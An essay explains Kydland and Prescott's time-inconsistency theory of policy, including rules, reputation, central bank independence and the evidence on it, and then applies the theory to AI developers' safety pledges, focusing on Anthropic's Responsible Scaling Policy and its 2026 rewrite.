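# Kydland and Prescott's Time Inconsistency of Optimal Plans and the Credibility of AI Commitments

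## The 1977 argument that the best plan will not be carried out

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best for its maker when the time comes to carry it out, even though the maker's goals and information have not changed. People who foresee this will not believe the plan. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) worked out what this means for governments. The article helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

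Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose that a society would be better off with no houses there, but that if houses were built, it would do better to pay for dams and levees than to let them flood. The government announces that it will build no levees. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere, and the government would never have to follow through. But people can work out that the government will protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build, and the army engineers then build the levees. Ruling out levees was the best policy ex ante, before people had acted on their expectations of what the government would do, but building them is the best policy ex post, after people have acted.

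Patents raise the same problem. A government wants to promise inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invent, but once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it.

### Steering the economy before 1977

Economists asked how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of monopoly, but hardly any thought a government should decide again each year whether to honour the patents it had granted. For monetary and fiscal policy, however, they usually advised governments to do whatever was best given the current situation, and they had a powerful technique for working out what that was.

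The technique was optimal control, which engineers had developed for steering machines. The planner specifies how a system moves and the desired outcome, then computes the best setting of the controls at each moment, given the system's current state and that later settings will be chosen in the same way. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) traces how the technique entered economics. In 1949, A. W. Phillips, an electrical engineer at the London School of Economics, built a hydraulic computer that used water running through glass tubes to represent national income. By the 1970s the Federal Reserve had a model with hundreds of equations, and some economists wanted to replace its set of simulated policies with the single path that optimal control would select. About 40 economists and 20 engineers met at Princeton in May 1972 to explore what the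 two fields could do together.

This is discretion in its most competent form, in which the policymaker always chooses whatever is best at that moment, bound by no earlier promise. The alternative is a rule, a policy fixed in advance that the policymaker cannot freely change. Friedman (1948) had already argued for rules in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, but for a different reason, which was that officials know too little to time their actions well. They take time to notice that the economy needs help and more time to act, and the action takes effect later still. If those lags are long and variable, a stimulus meant for a slump may arrive in the recovery and make the swings worse. Friedman therefore wanted taxes and unemployment relief to respond automatically to the business cycle.

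Milton Friedman was still arguing along these lines in January 1977, months before the Kydland and Prescott article appeared, when he debated monetary policy with Franco Modigliani at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. He doubted that he, Modigliani or anybody else knew how to adjust the money supply to offset a shock (Modigliani and Friedman 1977, *The Monetarist Controversy*). He had also come to think that politics mattered at least as much as this lack of knowledge, because whoever controlled the money supply would face enormous pressure to accommodate changes that should not be accommodated.

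Friedman's two reasons no longer apply if the policymaker is well informed and free from pressure. Kydland and Prescott assumed policymakers who know the size and timing of their actions' effects and pursue an objective on which the whole society agrees, and found that discretion still fails. It fails, they argued, because an economy, unlike a machine, contains people who forecast what the policymaker will do next and act on the forecast today, not because policymakers are "stupid or evil".

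The argument assumes that people have rational expectations, meaning that they forecast policy as well as they can from the available information, which includes the policymaker's incentives. It works even if people can only partly predict policy, as when they expect tax cuts in a recession. Kydland and Prescott were originally trying to apply optimal control to a world with rational expectations. They noticed that the answers were not the best attainable, but at first considered this a minor problem. Criticism from the economist Christopher Sims helped change their minds.

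### The two-period model

The general argument takes two periods. In each one the government sets a policy, p₁ and then p₂, and private people make decisions, x₁ and then x₂. Society's welfare depends on all four:

S(x₁, x₂, p₁, p₂)

Private decisions follow from policy and from earlier private decisions:

x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂)

The important symbol is the p₂ in the first of these two lines. People choose x₁ before second-period policy happens, but they forecast that policy, and their forecast affects their choice.

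Now let the second period arrive. The government chooses p₂ to make S as large as possible, and x₁ is by then a fact. Its best choice satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂p₂ + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0

The first term is the benefit or harm from a small change in p₂ through its effect on second-period private decisions. The second is the change's direct benefit or harm. When the two cancel, the government cannot do better by raising or lowering p₂. Kydland and Prescott called the result the consistent policy. Discretion produces this policy, and people can believe in it because the government will want to carry it out.

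A government choosing the whole plan at the start, and able to stick to it, would solve a different equation:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂p₂ + ∂S/∂p₂ + ∂X₁/∂p₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The extra term is the effect of second-period policy on first-period decisions, multiplied by the effect of those decisions on social welfare, both directly and through x₂. Under the consistent policy, the government leaves this term out because by the second period it can no longer change x₁.

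In the flood plain example, p₂ is the quantity of levees and x₁ is the number of houses. People build more houses when they expect more levees, so ∂X₁/∂p₂ is positive. Each extra house is a net loss to society, so the bracket is negative. The extra term is therefore negative, so the best plan has fewer levees than the government will actually build.

The two conditions coincide only if the extra term is zero. This happens if expected policy has no influence on what people do in the first period, or if a small change in what they do makes no difference to social welfare. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, says in words that, for the conditions to differ, people's anticipations of policy must matter for their current choices, and those choices must affect others in ways that the people making them do not take into account. If either requirement is not met, a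 government can choose policy freely at each date without doing harm.

The government in the second period weighs every consequence its decision can still have, so it is not being shortsighted. But in Kydland and Prescott's account, nothing makes later policymakers consider how the expectation of their choices affected people earlier.

Chatelain and Ralf credit the mathematical core of the argument to two electrical engineers, Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz, who showed in 1973 that when a leader announces a strategy to a follower, the strategy that is best at the start is no longer best at any later date. Kydland cited them in 1975. Simaan recalled in 2020 that he and Cruz had not made the connection with macroeconomics. Chatelain and Ralf also object to the most quoted line of the 1977 abstract, that there is "no way" to apply control theory to economic planning when expectations are rational.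 Their objection has some merit, because economists soon learned to compute the optimal plan with control methods by assuming that the government binds itself at the start. But these methods cannot make a government carry out the plan if it remains free to change it.

### Inflation and unemployment

The article's best-known application concerns a government that dislikes both inflation and unemployment. Kydland and Prescott presented it as a diagram. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004), in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, gives it in a form that can be worked with numbers:

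u = u* − α(π − πᵉ)

S = −½(u − ku*)² − ½γπ²

In the first equation, u is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. Unemployment equals its natural rate, u*, unless inflation differs from what people expected. Workers and firms fix wages in advance based on the prices they expect, so if prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. The strength of this effect is α.

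The second equation is the government's objective. The government wants unemployment of ku*, where k is less than one, and zero inflation, and it incurs a loss if it misses either target. The weight γ measures how much it dislikes inflation.

Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 6 percent and k is 0.5, so the government wants 3 percent unemployment. Suppose also that α and γ are both 0.5. If the public believes the government's promise of zero inflation and the government keeps it, unemployment stays at 6 percent and S is −4.5.

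But once people have believed the promise and signed their wage contracts, a little inflation does almost no harm and brings unemployment down towards the target. The government gains by adding inflation until the benefit of slightly lower unemployment, α(u − ku*), equals the harm from slightly higher inflation, γπ. This happens at 2 percent inflation, where unemployment has fallen to 5 percent and S has risen to −3. Breaking the promise therefore improves the outcome by the government's own measure, which is also society's.

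People with rational expectations can do this calculation too. But if they expect 2 percent, the government's best choice rises to about 2.7 percent, because it takes more inflation to surprise them. With these numbers, its best choice is 2 percent plus a third of whatever people expect. Expected and chosen inflation are equal only at 3 percent, where nobody is surprised, unemployment is back at 6 percent, and S is −6.75.

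| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 6 | −4.5 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| People foresee the breach | 3 | 3 | 6 | −6.75 |
| People disbelieve the promise but the government keeps it | 3 | 0 | 7.5 | −10.125 |

The government would prefer the outcome in the second row, but it cannot reach it when people understand its incentives. It must choose between the first row, which requires that it be unable to break its word, and the third. Being free to do what is best at each moment lowers welfare by 2.25 units and does not reduce unemployment. The last row shows why good intentions are not enough. Once people expect 3 percent inflation, a government that delivers zero raises unemployment to 7.5 percent and does worse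 than if it had delivered the 3 percent.

In general, inflation under discretion is α(1 − k)u*/γ, so a government that cares less about inflation (a lower γ) gets more of it. Halving γ in the example doubles inflation to 6 percent and leaves unemployment at 6 percent.

The formula also shows that the result depends on k. If k were one, the government would be content with the natural rate and would have no reason to surprise the public. Chatelain and Ralf conclude that the example is about a government whose aims differ from those of the public. The usual reply is that taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below the efficient level, so the public would also welcome a lower unemployment rate. Either way, the argument does not require the government and the public to have different aims. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a tax example in which the government cares only about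 the welfare of identical citizens. Before they save, it prefers a moderate tax on capital, since a heavy one would discourage saving. After they have saved, the tax can no longer reduce the amount of capital, so a government that needs a great deal of revenue takes all the income from capital before it taxes wages. Citizens foresee this and save nothing, so the whole tax burden falls on their wages.

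### The tax-credit simulations and the two-year delay

Kydland and Prescott also tried to show what happens when a government repeatedly updates its policy using the best available statistics. They simulated an industry in which new plant takes two periods to become productive and rapid expansion is expensive. The government offers firms a tax credit for investing and varies it to keep output and investment near their targets.

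The government starts with an investment tax credit that it has never varied. Economists estimate how firms invest under that passive policy, and the government computes the best way to vary the credit, wrongly assuming that firms will keep investing in the same way. But firms look ahead, and a new policy gives them new reasons to invest sooner or to wait. When their behaviour shifts, the economists say that the structure of the economy has changed, and the government computes another policy from the new estimates.

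The process usually settled on a policy, and whenever it did, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple rule that performed better, typically by a wide margin. In one run, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but performance worsened after the third, and the final policy was decidedly worse than never varying the credit. This was roughly equivalent to the variables missing their targets by an extra 10 percent on average. Another run, with different weights on the targets and a different pattern of demand, never settled. Each revision of the policy changed investment behaviour more than the last, and the swings around the targets kept growing.

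The published article only briefly summarizes these runs, which model an invented industry with parameters that Kydland and Prescott called "not unreasonable". Chatelain and Ralf object that the runs do not illustrate time inconsistency at all, because the damage comes from a government that misunderstands how firms respond, whereas the government in the two-period model understands everything. This objection seems right about the run that never converged but is less convincing about the others. In those, the government's estimates correctly described investment under the policy in force, and the policy was consistent in the article's own sense but still inferior to a rule.

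Kydland and Prescott therefore proposed steady growth of the money supply and constant tax rates as the safer course until economists had a tested theory of the business cycle. After that, governments should compare rules by their likely effects and adopt one that works well. The rule should be simple, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from it. It should also be hard to change. For example, Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years.

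Such a delay is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or penalizes it enough to deter it. *Time Consistency*, on the economics site Money and Banking, similarly distinguishes a later policymaker who has no opportunity to renege from one who has no incentive to. The delay removes the opportunity, because a surprise inflation works only on people who have already fixed their wages, and with two years' notice most of them can renegotiate first. A delay protects a promise only if it outlasts the decisions people made in reliance on it, so the same delay would do little for the flood plain. Houses last for decades and would still be there when the government built levees it had announced two years earlier.

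A contingent rule states in advance how the required action changes with circumstances. For example, it might raise the tax credit by a stated amount when investment falls. An escape clause lets the promiser set the rule aside under stated conditions, sometimes with a stated penalty. Kydland and Prescott allowed for one when they suggested making rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations".

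Kydland and Prescott thought the argument applied well beyond economic management. For example, a majority of workers might rationally want a constitution that forbids them to seize capitalists' wealth, because people save more when they feel safe from seizure, and a larger stock of capital raises wages. They also suspected that fear of future price controls was already holding back investment in oil.

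### Changed preferences, news and rivals

People abandon plans for many reasons, and three of them are easy to confuse with time inconsistency.

One is a change in preferences, as when someone resolves in the morning to save money and in the evening wants to spend it. Economists had studied this since the 1950s, starting with Robert Strotz. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences separates that literature from the 1977 argument, in which the objective S stays the same throughout. *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy* (2019) likewise traces the inconsistency to the way a policy shifts people's expectations, with preferences held constant. One can tell the two problems apart by asking whether the planner would still abandon the plan if nobody else's behaviour depended on predicting it. The person who wants to spend in the evening still would. The government on the flood plain would keep its plan,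 because if the number of houses did not depend on expected levees, the extra term in its equation would vanish and the plan that was best at the start would still be best later. Money and Banking and many others illustrate the 1977 problem with Odysseus, who was tied to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' song. By this test he is a poor example, because the song changes what he wants whether or not anyone predicts what he will do.

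A policymaker may also depart from a plan because of new information. A central bank that planned to raise interest rates and then cuts them because a bank has failed may be doing what a sensible plan would have required. If the promiser would depart from the plan even when no news arrived between the promise and the date for keeping it, information is not the reason. This is true of the inflation example, which contains no uncertainty. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) analyses the opposite case, in which a policymaker revises an interest-rate path each period as shocks arrive but makes no announcement on which the public relies. If the policymaker knows how the economy works, the revised path is on average the same as the original plan, and the freedom to revise never makes the expected result worse. In the inflation example, the policymaker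 always departs from the plan in the same direction, and the freedom to do so causes the harm.

The last is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rivals would both gain from restraint but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. The test is whether a promiser would gain by binding itself alone. A government that binds itself to zero inflation does gain, moving from −6.75 to −4.5. A rival that unconditionally binds itself to hold back, while the other remains free, goes from 1 to 0, so it needs an agreement that binds both.

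Conflict among private people and a government's inability to bind itself can occur together. Stokey points out that the harmony of interests in Kydland and Prescott's examples is partly an illusion, because private people have similar payoffs but do not act as a team. On the flood plain, each family gains from its own protected house while everyone shares the cost of the levees. This conflict makes the families' building harmful to society, but the government still fails to keep its promise. If it could bind itself, it would stop the building without needing the families to agree.

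## Remedies, objections and the Nobel Prize, 1978 to the present

After 1977, economists looked for ways to make government promises believable. Kydland and Prescott had proposed simple rules that are slow to change. But a simple rule may be too rigid in an emergency, and the government can often repeal it.

### Reputation

In the inflation example, the government makes one promise and has one chance to break it. A real government faces the temptation every year, and people it has deceived may not believe its next promise. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked whether the fear of losing public trust could replace a binding rule. In their model, people believe the announced inflation rate if the government met their expectations in the previous period. If it did not, they expect the discretionary rate for one period and then trust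 the government again. The government keeps its promise if the loss from a period of distrust, discounted because it comes later, is at least as large as today's gain from surprise inflation.

In the inflation example, a government that breaks a believed promise of zero inflation gains 1.5 units of S that year, then loses 2.25 the next year because the public distrusts it. The government therefore keeps its promise if it values next year's welfare at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

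Barro and Gordon's own model is less favourable, because each extra point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit however many points came before. The gain from cheating then equals the undiscounted loss, so a government that discounts the future at all cannot credibly promise zero inflation. The lowest rate it can credibly promise is

D(1 − q)/(1 + q)

where D is inflation under discretion and q is the weight that the government puts on the next period relative to this one. If D is 3 percent, a government with a q of 0.9 can promise about 0.16 percent, while one with a q of 0.5 can promise only 1 percent. Barro and Gordon expected q to fall during wars, and inflation to rise as a result.

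Repeated play can also sustain bad outcomes. In this model, any inflation rate between the lowest credible one and D can persist. If people expect 2 percent and would lose trust after any departure from it, the government does best to deliver 2 percent. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, wrote of the "bootstrap character" of such outcomes, since people's beliefs give the government a reason to confirm them. Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, noted that a reputation might never develop. Reputation therefore makes low inflation possible, but the theory does not explain how a society would settle on it.

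The threat of distrust also works only if there is always a next period. If everyone knew which period was the last, the government would have nothing to lose by inflating in it. People would expect that, so the government would have no trust to protect in the period before and would inflate then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so people would not believe the promise even at the start.

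People must also be able to see whether the government has kept its word. Stokey considers a central bank that can either fix its exchange rate, which everyone can observe, or control the growth of the money supply, which people can only infer from inflation. If it controls money growth, bad luck sometimes looks like cheating, and the bank loses trust even though it kept its word. A bank that could bind itself would choose whichever method kept inflation steadier, but one that relies on its reputation may do better with the exchange rate, even if inflation then varies somewhat more.

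### Conservative central bankers and contracts

A government can also hand the decision to someone who is less tempted. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the inflation example, society's weight on inflation, γ, is 0.5. A banker with a γ of 1 chooses inflation of 1.5 percent instead of 3, and S, still calculated with society's γ, rises from −6.75 to −5.06. People believe in the lower rate because the banker will want to deliver it. Once they have fixed their wages, the legislature will want more inflation than the banker chooses, but it has reason to reappoint the banker because doing so keeps expected inflation down for the next period.

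Rogoff found that the banker's weight on inflation should be large but finite, because the economy suffers shocks. Without them, the best banker would care only about inflation. Suppose that, after people have fixed their wages, a shock would raise unemployment from 6 to 9 percent if inflation did not change. A government with society's preferences would allow some extra inflation and hold unemployment to 8 percent. The banker with a γ of 1 would let it reach 8.4 percent, and one who cared only about inflation would let it reach 9 percent.

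In 1995 Carl Walsh proposed a contract that penalizes the central banker by a fixed amount for each point of inflation. In the example, the right penalty is worth 1.5 units of S per percentage point, which equals the gain per point from the first small increase in inflation when people expect none. Because the penalty per point is constant, it lowers inflation by 3 points in both good and bad years, and the banker still responds to shocks as society would wish.

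| Who sets policy | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation after the shock | Unemployment after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government with discretion | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Banker with γ = 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Banker with society's preferences, under Walsh's contract | 0 | 2 | 8 |

An inflation target can have the same effect as the contract, according to *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The government takes the inflation rate it wants, subtracts the inflation that discretion would add, and sets the result as the target. In the example, it would tell the bank to aim for −3 percent, and the bank would produce zero inflation. With either a contract or a target, someone must hold the central bank to its instructions. In practice, the penalties are public hearings, damage to the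 banker's reputation and the risk of losing the job.

### Rules that can bend

Barro and Gordon also worked out the best contingent rule for a government whose need for surprise inflation varies, for instance because it sometimes has to pay for a war. The rule allows high inflation in emergencies. In calm periods, however, the government must keep inflation below what people expect, even if this causes a recession, because otherwise people would expect high inflation all the time.

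Barro thought that governments had done something similar under the gold standard. They tended to stop converting their currencies into gold during wars, which he did not necessarily regard as breaking the rules. Returning to gold at the old price afterwards probably helped to enforce those rules. But he warned that people can easily mistake a legitimate exception for cheating, and that policymakers will be inclined to blame high inflation on some emergency. He therefore favoured limiting exceptions to well-defined events such as major wars. Rogoff saw difficulties even with a wartime exception, because lawmakers would have to define a war and specify what happens to the money supply afterwards. A vaguer clause would cover more unforeseeable events, but governments could abuse it more easily.

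In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed attaching a penalty to the exception instead of defining it. In her model, the government appoints a conservative central banker but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. In the inflation example, suppose a rule requires zero inflation and everyone expects the government to follow it. Overruling it in an ordinary year would gain the government 1.5 units of S. After the rare shock that pushes unemployment to 9 percent, it would gain 6. A penalty between 1.5 and 6 would therefore protect the rule in ordinary years and still allow an escape in the emergency. The government need not use the escape clause, because Lohmann's banker sees when the government is about to intervene and allows just enough inflation to prevent it. If the government can waive the penalty, however, the original commitment problem returns.

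Central banks also revise their rules. New Zealand's began with an inflation target of 0 to 2 percent in 1990, widened it to 0 to 3 in 1996 and moved it to 1 to 3 in 2002. Clayton and Schaab (2023), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, showed that such revisions need not weaken a commitment. In their model, the central bank incurs a penalty of b(π − τ), where π is inflation, τ is the target and b is the penalty for each point of inflation above the target. The bank may change b and τ for the next period but not for the current one. People have taken a new target into account by the time it applies, so the bank cannot use the change to surprise them.

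The bank in this model knows more about the economy than anyone else, which gives it a reason to lie. If it persuaded firms that inflation would be low, it could get more output today. But the target follows the bank's own forecast, so understating future inflation would lower its next target and expose it to a larger penalty. The two effects cancel exactly, so the bank does best to tell the truth. How much notice a revision needs depends on how far ahead people rely on the target. In one standard version of the model, almost all the promises that matter fall within five years, and the Bank of Canada also reviews its target every five years. Clayton and Schaab assume that the government can punish the bank without any loss to itself and will do so.

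### The evidence on independent central banks

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Those with more independent central banks had lower and less variable inflation, but their growth and unemployment differed little from the others'. This fits the 1977 argument, in which discretion raises inflation without lowering unemployment. It fits Rogoff's model less well, because in that model a conservative central banker makes employment more variable.

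But the evidence consisted of scatter diagrams, which did not account for other differences between the countries. The Congressional Research Service's 2007 review, *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, points out that the evidence also included years when fixed exchange rates left most central banks little freedom. When Jeffrey Fuhrer controlled for other economic conditions in 1997, the relationship between independence and inflation was no longer statistically significant. In the same year, Campillo and Miron used only data from 1973 to 1994, after fixed exchange rates had broken down. They found a large and significant effect in 18 high-income countries, even after controlling for political instability, openness to trade and income.

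Low inflation may also have had causes other than central bank independence. An early study of twelve countries found significantly lower inflation only in the two with the most independent type of central bank, Germany and Switzerland. If voters there particularly disliked inflation, that might explain both the low inflation and the independent central banks, and the banks' legal status might have added little. Several studies also found that limits on lending to the government mattered more than protecting the bank's board from politicians. Such limits make it harder for a government to pay its bills by printing money, but the temptation to do that is different from the one in the inflation example.

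Parkin (2012), in *Central Bank Laws and Monetary Policy Outcomes*, reviewed three decades of this research. One analysis pooled 59 studies and found that central bank independence is associated with lower inflation. Another study estimated that each extra 10 points on a 100-point scale of independence lowered inflation by 0.65 percentage points, and attributed nearly two-thirds of the fall in inflation in the 1990s to greater independence. Parkin concluded more cautiously that independence makes inflation less variable and might lower its average, whereas inflation targets lower average inflation whether or not the central bank is independent.

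Newer studies follow countries before and after they change their laws, which gives better evidence about cause. Romelli (2025) examined 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that reforms strengthened control of the money supply, with larger reforms taking ten years to have their full effect. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, found that independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run, and more in developing countries than in rich ones. The effect on credibility seems modest. A study described in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) measured credibility by how close inflation came to official targets, and found that an average reform between 1990 and 2020 raised it by 6 percent after ten years. Independence probably reduces inflation, but slowly and by an uncertain amount.

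### Objections to delegation

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that a contract between a government and its central bank would "merely relocate" the inconsistency. Once people have signed their wage contracts, the government wants surprise inflation as much as an unrestrained central bank would. It therefore has no reason to penalize the bank for creating it, and may dismiss a banker who refuses.

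Rogoff had considered a similar objection in 1986, that a central bank is a "mere veil" for the government. He replied that revoking a bank's powers takes time, because legislatures hold hearings and debates, and because lenders and others who would lose from a surprise have reason to stall. Even a short delay can protect the promise, as with Kydland and Prescott's two-year notice for new rules.

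This reply works only where governments respect their own procedures. Alex Cukierman, whose work Parkin summarizes, compared 68 countries and measured how often each replaced the head of its central bank. The average term ranged from 13 months in Argentina to 33 years in Iceland. Of nine measures of independence, only this turnover rate was significantly related to inflation. That supports McCallum, because a law protecting the banker has little effect if the government ignores it. But inflation also predicted turnover, so some governors may have lost their jobs because prices had already risen.

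Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, objected that the model misdescribes central bankers, who in his experience do not try to push unemployment below its natural rate. If he is right, k in the inflation example equals one, and discretion produces no extra inflation. One reply is that governments may have solved the problem by choosing such people. A banker with a k of one would deliver zero inflation in an ordinary year and respond to the shock exactly as one under Walsh's contract would. The model would then explain why a society should want central bankers like those Blinder knew, but not how they behave in office. Blinder's point also leaves room for other explanations of the high inflation of the 1970s. Stokey suspects that many of the worst policy mistakes came from incompetence or pressure from interest groups, not from time inconsistency.

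McCallum also argued that a central bank can resist temptation without a binding rule. He thought it could behave as if it had one, and people would eventually notice. The United States offers some support for this. Inflation fell from double digits in 1979 to about 4 percent in the late 1980s, although no new law required it. The Federal Reserve did announce targets for money growth from October 1979 to late 1982, but Barro saw no sign in the data that money growth had become notably steadier.

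The disinflation hurt the economy, however. McCallum (2004), in *The 2004 Nobel Prize in Economics*, notes that monetary economists typically blame tight money for the recession of 1981 to 1983. This is roughly what the inflation example predicts when a government keeps inflation low but people did not believe it would. The episode therefore shows that a central bank can gain credibility without a binding rule, but that the public may suffer badly while it does so.

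### The 2004 Nobel Prize

In October 2004 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Kydland and Prescott the economics prize. It credited their 1977 article with showing that the need for credible policy places an extra constraint on a government, and with working out how much worse outcomes are when the government cannot bind itself. In the Academy's view, the article also offered an explanation for why many governments in the 1970s kept promising to reduce inflation and failed. They may have been rational but unable to commit themselves. The prize also recognized a 1982 article in which Kydland and Prescott explained business cycles largely by changes in technology.

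The Academy acknowledged that other economists had come close to the same idea. Ronald Coase had described a related problem for private firms in 1972. A monopolist selling a durable good wants its first customers to believe the price will stay high, but once they have bought, it gains by cutting the price for everyone else. Customers who foresee the cut wait for it, so the firm loses early sales to its own later, lower price.

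According to the Academy, the 1977 article also moved economists from judging single decisions to designing institutions. The Academy said that central-bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and the planning of the European Central Bank, drew extensively on the research that followed, and that such reforms were "arguably" an important reason for the low inflation of the time. In New Zealand, average inflation fell from 12.5 percent in the 1980s to 2 percent in the 1990s. But inflation also fell in countries without comparable reforms. Over the same two decades, it fell from 5.6 to 3 percent in the United States and from 3.3 to 2.4 percent in Switzerland, whose central bank was already among the most independent.

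## AI developers' safety pledges, 2023 to December 2026

In 2023, AI developers began to promise publicly that they would hold back models they could not make safe. Such a promise can benefit a developer long before a dangerous model exists. Researchers may join the developer because they think it is careful, customers may trust it, and lawmakers may decide not to intervene. The promise becomes a disadvantage later, if the developer has to stop while its rivals continue.

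### A lab that promises to pause

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI lab gains 10 in each period in which it is believed. Each period also brings a 0.25 chance that its newest model crosses a danger threshold. If that happens, pausing lowers the lab's payoff by 30 through lost revenue and a weaker competitive position, while continuing lowers it by 18 because of the risk of an accident. A lab that nobody believes does not get the 10, and it always continues.

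The lab averages 10 − 0.25 × 30, or 2.5, per period if it keeps the pledge, compared with −0.25 × 18, or −4.5, if it is not believed. It would therefore gain 7 per period if it could bind itself. But by the time a model crosses the threshold, the lab has already had that period's benefit from being believed, and continuing leaves it 12 better off than pausing.

Reputation might make the lab keep its pledge. Suppose that after one breach nobody ever believes it again. Continuing then leaves the lab 12 better off now but 7 worse off in every later period. With q again as the weight on the next period, the lab keeps the pledge when 7q/(1 − q) is at least 12, which means q must be at least 0.63. If people forgave a breach after one period, as in Barro and Gordon's model, the lab would lose at most 7 and would always continue.

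Now suppose tougher rivals raise the cost of pausing to 50. Keeping the pledge is still better on average, but only by 2 a period, and the gain from breaking it rises to 32.

| Cost of pausing | Gain per period from being able to bind itself | Gain from continuing at the threshold | Lowest q at which reputation works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 12 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2 | 32 | 0.94 |
| 58 | 0 | 40 | None |

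Competition can undo a pledge in two ways. When the cost is below 58, competition makes the lab more tempted to break a pledge that is still worth having, which is time inconsistency. Above 58, even a lab that could bind itself would not make the pledge. When a lab blames competition for a broken pledge, outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

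Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy was a contingent rule under which Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic would pause training if it could not get those safeguards ready in time. The policy specified the safeguards for the next levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined.

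The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy had an escape clause for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, had a wider clause under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. This penalty was mild compared with the one in Lohmann's model, which is large enough to deter policymakers from using the escape clause in ordinary times.

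Anthropic also loosened the policy in smaller ways. According to its version history (Anthropic 2026), it once completed its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and in version 2.0 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, when it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it widened the class of insiders its security did not have to stop. These changes were minor, but they show that Anthropic could adjust the rule when it began to bind.

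Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It states that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

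In Appendix A, Anthropic retains a narrower promise to delay, which depends on competitors. The promise covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

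These are contingent rules, but they leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic argued, the least careful companies would decide how fast the industry moved, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. On this account, a lab does not gain by binding itself alone, which by the first section's test makes the problem a prisoner's dilemma, not time inconsistency. But rivalry alone does not explain why Anthropic changed the policy when it did, because it had rivals in 2023 too and wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

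New information explains more of the timing. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Government policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels. A sensible plan would change in response to such discoveries, but a contingent rule could have specified some of the responses in advance, as the 2024 escape clause did for the case of careless rivals.

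Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite by arguing that the old policy had design flaws and created pressure to judge models as below the thresholds. The design flaws are another kind of new information, but the pressure is much closer to the 1977 argument. In the example, a lab that declares a dangerous model safe saves 12 without openly breaking its pledge, and outsiders cannot tell that model from a safe one.

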